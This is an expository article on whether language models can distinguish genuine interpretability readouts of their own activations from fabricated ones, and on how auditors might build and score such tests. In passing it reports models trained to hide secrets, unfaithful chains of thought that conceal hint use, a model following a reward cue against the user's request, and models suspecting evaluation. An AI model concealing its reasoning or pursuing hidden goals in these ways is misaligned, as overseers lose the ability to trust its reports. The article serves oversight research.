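# Whether language models can tell genuine records of their own internal activity from fabricated ones

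## What records of a model's internal activity are and how one could be checked

A large language model is a program that continues text. It does this through a long calculation, and researchers have built tools that turn parts of that calculation into words or numbers. Someone can show the model such a record and ask whether it really came from the model's own processing. This matters to anyone who wants to use a model's statements about itself as evidence, because if a model accepts invented records as readily as real ones, its acceptance is no evidence that a record is real.

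In a case from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model's visible response did not mention the fabrication. Meanwhile, Anthropic's J-lens, a tool that converts a model's internal state into words, returned a list that Forkast reported was mostly words like "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The auditor could then paste this list into the conversation, tell the model that these concepts were active while it answered, and ask whether the list is real. In other runs, the auditor could paste a list that a colleague made up, or one that contradicts itself, for instance by placing a concept at a layer that the model does not have. The model should accept the J-lens list and reject the others. No published experiment appears to have compared real, invented and contradictory lists in this way,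 so the evidence comes from closely related tests.

### Four kinds of record

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activation. The model uses the activation after the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A concept such as fraud is usually spread over many of the numbers in an activation, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. It behaves approximately like a direction, so adding the right list of numbers to the activation strengthens the concept and subtracting that list weakens it.

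A record can be a readout in words, like the J-lens list, or a numerical score. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from an activation whether, for example, a sentence is positive or negative. They then showed the model the estimate as a whole number from 0 to 100. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is also a record, and so is an earlier answer. Readouts and scores come from an instrument outside the model, and that instrument may be badly built. Chains of thought and earlier answers consist of tokens that the model chose, so they need no instrument, but someone can easily edit them without leaving a visible trace.

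### Where a record comes from and whether it is accurate

A "genuine" record can mean one that comes from this model working on this input, or one that describes the computation correctly. It is clearer to use the word only for origin and to ask about accuracy separately, because a record can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, and in the last it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". If that account were shown back to Gemini, it would be a genuine record, because Gemini wrote it, even though it is plainly false. Chains of thought have a milder form of this defect. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when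 researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A genuine readout can also be uninformative. In *J-Lens*, which describes a failed attempt to reproduce the method on the small, old model GPT-2, one version of the lens gave only nine different top words across all prompts, all generic filler.

A fabricated record can also be accurate. A colleague of the auditor who had read the bogus search results could write down "fake, false, fraud" without examining the model, and the list would match the model's activity fairly well. The model could then correctly answer either that the list was fabricated or that those concepts were active, so an experimenter who asks only "is this real?" can't tell whether the answer is about the list's origin or its accuracy.

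### Three routes to a correct verdict

A model can judge a record by its plausibility, as any reader could. After a page of bogus search results, a reader would expect "fraud" and "injection" but not "violin". A model can therefore get a high score using general knowledge alone, without knowing anything about its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) looked at earlier experiments in which models predicted labels that the experimenters had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the labels could be predicted without access to the activations.

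A model can also check a record through self-simulation, which means working through the input again, or imagining doing so, and asking whether the list resembles what it would produce. There is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own habits. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. Self-simulation shows what the model would compute, which may differ from what it did compute on the occasion in question. A forger who knows the model's habits can therefore produce a false record that passes this check.

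The remaining way to check the list is state access. The activations from the original computation may still be available when the model answers. If so, the model could in principle compare the list with them. Only this method could detect a forgery that is both plausible and typical of the model.

### When the original states are still available

Whether state access is open depends on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, moves information from one token to a later one. Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the activation of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, in a model with $L$ layers. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels:

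$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \ \ (i \le j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

The expression on the left is attention. When the model computes layer $\ell+1$ for token $j$, it can use the layer-$\ell$ activations of all earlier tokens, and the key-value cache holds what it needs from them. The expression on the right is the written text. The top activation determines the probabilities $p_i$, the model picks the next token $x_{i+1}$ from them, and that token goes back in as input at the bottom. This channel is narrow, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17, bits.

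Information from an earlier state can only travel upwards through attention. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a limitation of the design. In a 64-layer model with a readout from layer 40, the tokens of the auditor's question can draw on the layer-40 activations of the search results only from layer 41 onwards. That leaves 24 layers to compare them with the list and turn the comparison into a "yes" or a "no". A readout from layer 62 leaves two layers, and one from the top layer leaves none. In that last case, unless the same information also exists lower down, only the token that the model wrote carries anything over. Tirosh and colleagues cite work that shows the effect of this restriction on questions that need two steps. Some models finished the first step too late for the remaining layers to complete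 the second, and routing the late activation back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

If the search results are still in the conversation, the server can recompute the model's activations even if it discarded the cache. The same weights applied to the same tokens give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't prevent this, because the chosen tokens are part of the text. But if someone altered the activations during the original run, recomputing them from the text will not reproduce the alteration.

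Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so a list pasted in after the search results cannot change the activations at the search results. But reading the list creates new activations. Any model that has just read the word "poison" has the concept of poison active at that point, so a model that checked only its current state would accept every list it saw. To judge whether a list is genuine, the model must use activations from tokens that came before the list.

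In a new conversation that contains only the list, the original activations are gone and the model has no text from which to recompute them. It can reach a correct verdict only from the list's plausibility or from knowledge of its own habits. Pasting the search results into the new conversation restores most of the material, but not exactly, because each activation depends on all the text before it, and a different system prompt or a missing earlier exchange will shift the numbers.

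The availability of this information doesn't prove that models use it, though one experiment suggests that they can. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept's activation pattern to an open 32-billion-parameter model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the pattern before asking about it. The model's answer still shifted under some prompts, an effect that could only have come through the cache. But comparing a stored state with a list of words is harder than detecting a disturbance, and *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives reasons to doubt that models have learned to do it. Models learn mostly by predicting text by other authors, and examining their own activations helps little with that. Each attention head, the component that fetches information from earlier tokens, fetches only a particular kind, so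 a head that helps with one introspective task may not help with another. A model trained on other people's uses of "I" and "you" also has no obvious reason to interpret "was this active in you?" as a question about its own activations.

### What counts as introspection

Whether a correct verdict deserves the name introspection depends on the definition, and the competing definitions pick out different routes.

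Comșa and Shanahan set the least demanding standard for introspection. They count a self-report, meaning a model's statement about its own states or processing, as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links the internal state to the report. Gemini's six-step account of writing the elephant poem doesn't qualify, because it most likely imitates what human writers say about their work. A report about temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is, can qualify. In one example, Gemini Pro 1.0 had no direct access to its temperature but correctly concluded that it was low because its recent responses were consistent and focused. This counts as introspection because the temperature had affected the responses that the model used to reach its conclusion.

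*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct report caused by an internal state is not necessarily introspection. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the reading, and the person correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection. For a process to count as introspection, the paper requires it to give information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of what philosophers call privileged access, the special way a person knows they are hungry while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs.

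They then tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. In a second test, the models did no better than the random baseline, and a model judging its own sentence was no more accurate than a different model judging the same sentence. These results are fairly strong evidence against privileged access to temperature in those models. They have less bearing on activations, which, unlike the temperature setting, a model can use when generating later tokens.

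Researchers disagree about what the outside observer should be allowed to use. Aoki and colleagues say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity when it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot. Song and colleagues allow the third party any method that takes no more computation. In the opening case, an auditor with the weights could run the J-lens again on the same text and compare the two lists. If that is as reliable as asking the model and takes no more computation, the model has no advantage by Song and colleagues' definition, even if its verdict is based on stored states. The J-lens list is also a poor test of strict privileged access, since a reader of the search results would have guessed "fake" and "fraud" anyway. A list containing words that such a reader would not expect would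 be a better test.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the description must derive from a metacognitive representation, an internal registering of the fact that the model is in that state. To illustrate the last criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is true, but the model had not internally registered the thought before it completed the sentence. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments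 give only indirect evidence on this criterion.

Suppose the model in the opening case correctly says that the J-lens list is real. How the definitions classify that answer depends on how the model reached it.

| How the model arrived at "real" | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, it finds the words plausible for bogus search results | No; the original state plays no part | No; any reader can do this | No; not grounded |
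| It infers the concepts from the wording of its earlier answer | Yes | No; an outsider can read the same answer | No; the influence runs through written text |
| In a new conversation, it works through the search results again and compares | Doubtful; no causal line from the original state | Yes, if it beats an outsider at equal cost | No; altering only the original state would not alter the verdict |
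| It compares the list with stored states in the same conversation | Yes | Yes, if it beats an outsider at equal cost | Meets the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality; the metacognitive one stays open |

The rows are less distinct in practice. While the search results are in context, even an ordinary judgement of plausibility depends on the activations that the J-lens read, because a model processes all text through its activations. Singh and colleagues make the general point with sentiment analysis, which also draws on internal states but isn't considered introspection. They add that a simple rule such as "report tampering whenever an activation is unusually large" would detect many interventions without representing anything about the model's states. Accuracy alone therefore cannot establish whether the metacognitive criterion holds. An experimenter can at least separate reading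 the text from access to internal states by changing the state, keeping the text the same, and checking whether the model's verdict changes with it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something unusual happened in their processing but fail to identify what it was. If the same is true for lists, a model might correctly reject a forged readout without being able to identify the word that doesn't belong.

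## Obtaining a genuine record and testing its accuracy

To get a genuine readout, an auditor runs the model on a text, picks a layer and a token, and saves the activation at that point. The activation certainly comes from the model, but the readout can still be wrong because a tool has to turn the activation into words. The kind of error to expect depends on what the tool computes or what its makers rewarded in training.

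### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens of the opening case is short for Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. Suppose someone slightly changes the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The change travels up through the remaining layers and, through attention, across to later tokens, where it shifts the activations after the last layer. For small changes the shift is roughly proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over token positions in a thousand prompts:

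$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The averaging removes much of what is peculiar to a single prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. To read an activation, the auditor multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the step that the model itself uses to turn its top activation into word probabilities:

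$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the result, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The readout consists of the most probable tokens.

The lens only ranks single tokens, so its output can't be a made-up story, but it can be uninformative or incomplete. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no entry of its own. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next word. The directions the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so even an accurate list leaves out most of what the activations contain.

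The J-lens seems to read the part of the model's activity that the model can talk about. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the model's representation of each item into the component that the lens can read and the remainder, which held about 93% of the variation. When they swapped the readable component for another item's, that other item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A J-lens list is therefore a favourable record to show a model, because a model that can't recognise content it could have put into words is unlikely to do better with the rest.

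### Tools that write sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces a description of several sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser (AV), receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to make the average error small:

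$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than outputting the average activation every time, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require $z$ to be readable or true. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both copies on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This training alone brought the measure to between 0.3 and 0.4. The descriptions therefore start as one model's guesses about another, and later training keeps whatever helps the reconstructor.

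Activation oracles answer questions instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model on about a million examples. Each example combined saved activations with a question whose answer the researchers knew, and training raised the probability of that answer. Some questions concerned a system prompt that the oracle could not see, others asked for a yes or no about the text (is the sentiment positive?), and a third group asked for the words just before or after the saved activations. To insert an activation $v_i$, the researchers put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and added $v_i$ to the activation $h_i$ at that token, scaled to the same length:

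$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each Taboo model, for example, gives hints about one secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best available method on three of four auditing tasks. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success by giving an autoencoder the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model. They recovered the secret word for most of the models.

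An accuracy of 21% is a real improvement on 4%, but the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. A model that rejected one of those wrong answers would be right about its content, even though the answer was genuine.

### Good reconstruction with false descriptions

The autoencoder is trained to produce descriptions that identify the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can do this while wrongly explaining what the activation does. There is some evidence for this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent autoencoder by Chalnev whose descriptions were specific enough to retrieve the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than its decoder did.

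Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the text the model had been reading. This comparison can't verify claims about the model's thinking, so they tested those in individual cases by other means, such as changing the activation. The text supported claims about general themes more often than claims about particulars. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description had the correct subject but also included a chronicle that the passage never names. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

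In an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers told Claude to write false, nonsensical statements related to each text. They trained an autoencoder's verbaliser and reconstructor on these statements, then ran the usual training for reconstruction. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a control that began with ordinary summaries. A judge model rated 0.7% of the autoencoder's claims true, compared with 7.6% for the control, which had started at 21%.

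In another run the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and training removed it within 100 steps. So training removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but a false statement can survive, possibly because it varies with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. The false descriptions also nearly always quoted the correct final word of the text, which may have carried much of the information. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and its control was far less accurate than Anthropic's autoencoder, so the percentages may not transfer. Still, it shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and get a high reconstruction score.

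### Answers that come from the tool's own knowledge

Any tool that contains a language model has a further source of error, because its output can include facts that the language model learned in training. If the model under study processes a sentence about Alice and a verbaliser reports her country of origin, the country may come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much the activations contribute. They took questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and compared two methods of verbalising activations with a plain model that was given the original text instead of activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method that trains the verbaliser and the plain model were both right 64% of the time on average, while the untrained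 method, Patchscopes, was right 38% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the plain model scored 68%, the trained method 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and gave only the reconstruction to a plain model. The plain model answered most types of question about as well as the trained verbaliser. A verbaliser could therefore pass these evaluations by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. Finally, Li and colleagues set up cases in which the verbaliser knew facts that the target model lacked, and the verbaliser made up answers from its own knowledge.

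These results concern earlier verbalisers, but the trained one learned from the same system-prompt questions that form part of activation oracles' training. The oracles' developers acknowledge that an oracle may report its own inferences as the model's. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine these clues itself and answer "Irish". If an auditor showed the model that answer, the model would be correct to reply that it hadn't reached that conclusion.

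The question can also hint at the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%. They prefer unprompted descriptions because an oracle asked whether the model sees its user as Russian could guess from the question that it does.

### Whether readouts explain behaviour

Auditors often want a readout to explain why a model did something, which is a stronger claim than saying a concept was active. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that produces checkable claims of this kind. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated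 the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

Each edit yields a claim, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was at most 15. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the probability that each of 1,294 such claims about Gemma was true. In one condition Claude saw only the transcript. In the others it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features.

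None of the tools significantly improved AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Access to a tool changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across different numbers of calls and token positions, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and with Qwen3-8B as the model under study.

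This does not show that the readouts were false. They nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript usually contained both already. The readouts rarely linked the two. A judge model found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Opus 4.8 did use the readouts, which sometimes helped it and sometimes misled it.

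The tools had done well in earlier auditing exercises, and the autoencoder had helped agents find the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that such exercises are easier because fine-tuning adds something that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt. They also describe their evaluation as a proxy, since anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly, whereas auditors need readouts most when no such test exists. In the accompanying post, they advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only.

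When a small model such as Qwen3-8B objects that a causal readout of it is mistaken, the objection deserves no more weight than one from another model with similar training. The same researchers trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions became about as good as those of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

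### Checking a readout by changing the activation

A more direct check is to change the activation based on the readout and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers have to make the prediction beforehand, because almost any change to an activation affects behaviour in some way.

The J-lens makes it fairly easy to test a readout's accuracy, because each word in its vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the activation. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the readout is accurate and the model uses the concept, replacing spider with ant should change the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the activation, left the rest unchanged, and the model answered 6.

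Over 50 such prompts, the exchange produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also exchanged the answers directly, to test whether the spider direction already contains some "8", in which case the first exchange would merely swap one answer for another. The direct swap took effect later than the first exchange, by about 17% of the model's depth, which supports the view that the model worked out the animal first and then the number.

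An auditor can test an autoencoder's description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time and some completions were garbled.

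Writing "mouse" into the description might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number even though the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match. This increased how often it gave odd numbers, and did so more than a random change did. The edited text contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

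A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the relevant information may be at a different layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have built a poor direction. A concept can also be present without affecting the behaviour the auditor measures. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping the concept of Spanish for French made the model name the language as French, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. An auditor who had tested only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the readout was false.

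Information can also guide a model's behaviour without appearing in the lens, so a word missing from a J-lens list may still correspond to something the model computed. For example, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers. Numbers did appear when the task was to state the length of a line.

Researchers can also test a readout by altering the model's internal state and seeing whether the readout changes accordingly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed list of candidate phrases and swaps the activation used to rank them to see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, the readout doesn't depend on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions that mention being under evaluation, a suspicion that models often don't state. On six evaluations, they pushed the activations towards or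 away from that concept, and the share of transcripts with such descriptions rose or fell as expected every time. They caution that the share is useful only for comparisons and does not measure how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated.

An auditor can combine these checks before using a readout in a test. The auditor first checks whether the readout changes when the activation does, then compares its claims about the text with the text itself. For the remaining claims, the auditor predicts a behavioural effect, changes the activation, and compares the result with that of a random change of the same size. All of this should happen in a separate run, because the model has to judge the readout in a conversation with unaltered activations. Otherwise, its judgment will be about a state that the readout doesn't describe.

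### Separate answer keys for origin and accuracy

Suppose an auditor shows a model 100 genuine autoencoder descriptions, 30 of which contain an invented detail, and asks whether each is real. A model that rejects exactly those 30 has made no mistake about their content. If the auditor scores only by origin, it has a false-alarm rate of 30%, and a better tool would have lowered that rate without any change in the model. Questions about origin and about accuracy therefore need different answer keys:

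| Readout shown to the model | Did a tool produce this from your activations? | Does it describe them correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, passed the checks | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine, with an invented detail | Yes | No, as to that detail |
| Invented by a colleague, but its content passed the checks | No | Yes |
| Invented, and the checks contradict it | No | No |

The answer key for a readout's origin comes from a log of the model version, exact text, layer, token and tool settings, and it can be complete. The answer key for accuracy will have gaps because some claims will neither pass nor clearly fail. The auditor should leave those claims out of the accuracy score instead of counting them as true because the readout is genuine. The auditor also has to judge accuracy claim by claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this for autoencoder descriptions, checking whether each claim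 is true of the activation and grounded in it.

Invented details about the text are the easiest to put in an accuracy key but are weak evidence about self-knowledge, since any reader of the passage on Korean records could see that the chronicle isn't there. Facts are more useful if the auditor knows them independently and the model may have inferred them without saying so. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The corpus records each writer's native language, so the auditor knows the answer without relying on the tool. An observer control is still necessary, because a careful reader might guess the language from the writer's mistakes.

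## Making false records and scoring the model's verdicts

To test a model with the readouts described above, an auditor also needs false ones. Suppose the genuine record is a J-lens list of words, layers and probabilities for the bogus search results in the opening case. The auditor can falsify this list in several ways, which differ greatly in what a model needs to reject the false version.

| Fabricated record | How the auditor makes it | What a model needs to reject it |
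|---|---|---|
| From another input | Runs the same tool on a different text | A sense of which words fit the text; if the two texts are close, knowledge of its own response to this one |
| From another model | Runs a different model on the same text | Knowledge of how its processing differs from that of other models |
| Shuffled | Keeps the words but reassigns their layers or probabilities | Knowledge of where, or how strongly, each concept was active |
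| One entry edited | Replaces one word with an equally likely one | Knowledge of whether that one concept was active |
| Invented outright | Writes a list without using the tool | Often just an eye for plausibility and style |
| Inconsistent | Lists probabilities that sum to more than one, a layer the model does not have, or a concept as both absent and dominant | Arithmetic, a fact about the model's design, or careful reading |

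If the model actually read a page of bogus search results, a list from a cake recipe is easy to catch, but a list from another such page is much harder because both lists will probably contain "fake" and "fraud". If the false list comes from another model, the auditor should produce it with the same kind of tool, since otherwise the model being tested may detect it by its unfamiliar format. Two models with similar training may also produce nearly the same list, in which case the false list would be largely accurate despite coming from the wrong model.

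Shuffling leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so the choice of words offers no clue. A reader who knows the tool could still spot a crude shuffle if, for example, clear topical words appear in the earliest layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Fakes with a single edited entry are the hardest to detect, and the model can also be asked which entry is false. In a list of ten words, guessing finds the edited one 10% of the time. If a model rejects edited lists but identifies the false entry no more often than that, the result would fit Lederman and Mahowald's view that models notice an anomaly without identifying it.

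A model can reject an inconsistent record without consulting its activations, so a correct verdict can't be evidence that it did. For example, a list that gives "fraud" a probability of 0.6 and "poison" 0.7 at the same position is false for every model and every input, because the probabilities add up to more than 1. Rejecting an entry for layer 80 of a 64-layer model also requires knowing the number of layers, which the model may have learned from published documentation or may not know at all. Inconsistent records are still useful as a check on attention, because a model that accepts a concept as both absent and dominant isn't reading the list carefully, and its other verdicts deserve little weight.

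Without such contradictions, models may treat fabricated material much like real material. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) compared real data panels with panels whose figures were all false but whose arithmetic still worked. Three Claude models committed to an answer on 40.3% of the fabricated panels and 40.3% of the real ones, compared with 1.4% when they saw no panel. With only 24 events, the true difference for those three models could be as large as 11 percentage points in either direction. Across all the models in the experiment, the difference was under one point, with a 90% interval from −4.5 to +2.7. The experiment is only loosely comparable to asking a model for a verdict on a readout, because the panels were not records of the model and the experiment measured whether models acted on them.

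### Controls

Every batch has to contain genuine records, because otherwise a model that calls everything fabricated gets full marks. The genuine and fabricated records should also match in length, format and plausibility. Researchers can check this by training a simple classifier on surface features such as length and word frequency. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, the model could do so from the same features, without access to its own states.

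Singh and colleagues added a stricter version of this check to the label-prediction tests described earlier. They randomly shuffled the labels before training the probe whose output the models had to predict. The probe still picked out a definite direction in the activations, so a model with access to its own activations could in principle have predicted the probe's output. But the direction no longer corresponded to any meaning in the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always choosing the more common label.

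The question should favour neither answer. "Has someone tampered with this?" encourages a yes, so "Is this record genuine or fabricated?" is better if the two options appear in random order. Singh and colleagues randomised the order in their experiments and still found that phrasing affected the models' answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing whether self-reports stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

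The prompt should also state what share of the records is fabricated. Otherwise each model has to assume a share, and two models of equal ability may flag very different numbers of records. Fabricated records may be far rarer in real use, which changes how likely a verdict of "fabricated" is to be correct. Finally, each record should go into its own copy of the conversation, because a model that sees several records for the same text can compare them and pick the one that differs.

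An observer control gives a second model the same text, records and question, reworded to ask about another model. If the observer scores as well as the first model, the first model's score doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar comparison, using tasks such as judging whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that models were about as good at detecting edits to other models' reasoning as to their own.

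A fresh copy of the same model isn't a fully independent observer, because when it reads the conversation it computes nearly the same activations as the original did. If the two score the same, the original may still have used its activations. A different model avoids this problem but may be a poorer reader, in which case the model under test would outscore it without any self-knowledge. It is safer to use several other models, at least one of them stronger than the model under test, and to compare the model with the best of them. A fresh copy is a useful observer when the experimenter has altered the original's activations, because the copy lacks the alteration.

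### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A hit is a fabricated record that the model calls fabricated, and a false alarm is a genuine record that it calls fabricated. Let $H$ be the share of fabricated records that are hits and $F$ the share of genuine records that are false alarms. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad \text{and} \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

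The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The formulas come from signal detection theory, which assumes that each record gives the model some evidence of fabrication and that the model answers "fabricated" whenever the amount of evidence exceeds a threshold. The theory also assumes that the amounts for genuine and fabricated records form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means that the model is biased towards answering "fabricated".

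The following numbers are invented. A model judges genuine records, plausible fakes and inconsistent fakes, and a different model serves as the observer.

| Judge and type of fake | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, plausible fakes | 70% | 40% | 0.52 − (−0.25) = 0.78 |
| Model, inconsistent fakes | 95% | 40% | 1.64 − (−0.25) = 1.90 |
| Observer, plausible fakes | 68% | 38% | 0.47 − (−0.31) = 0.77 |

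(The differences use unrounded values of $z$.)

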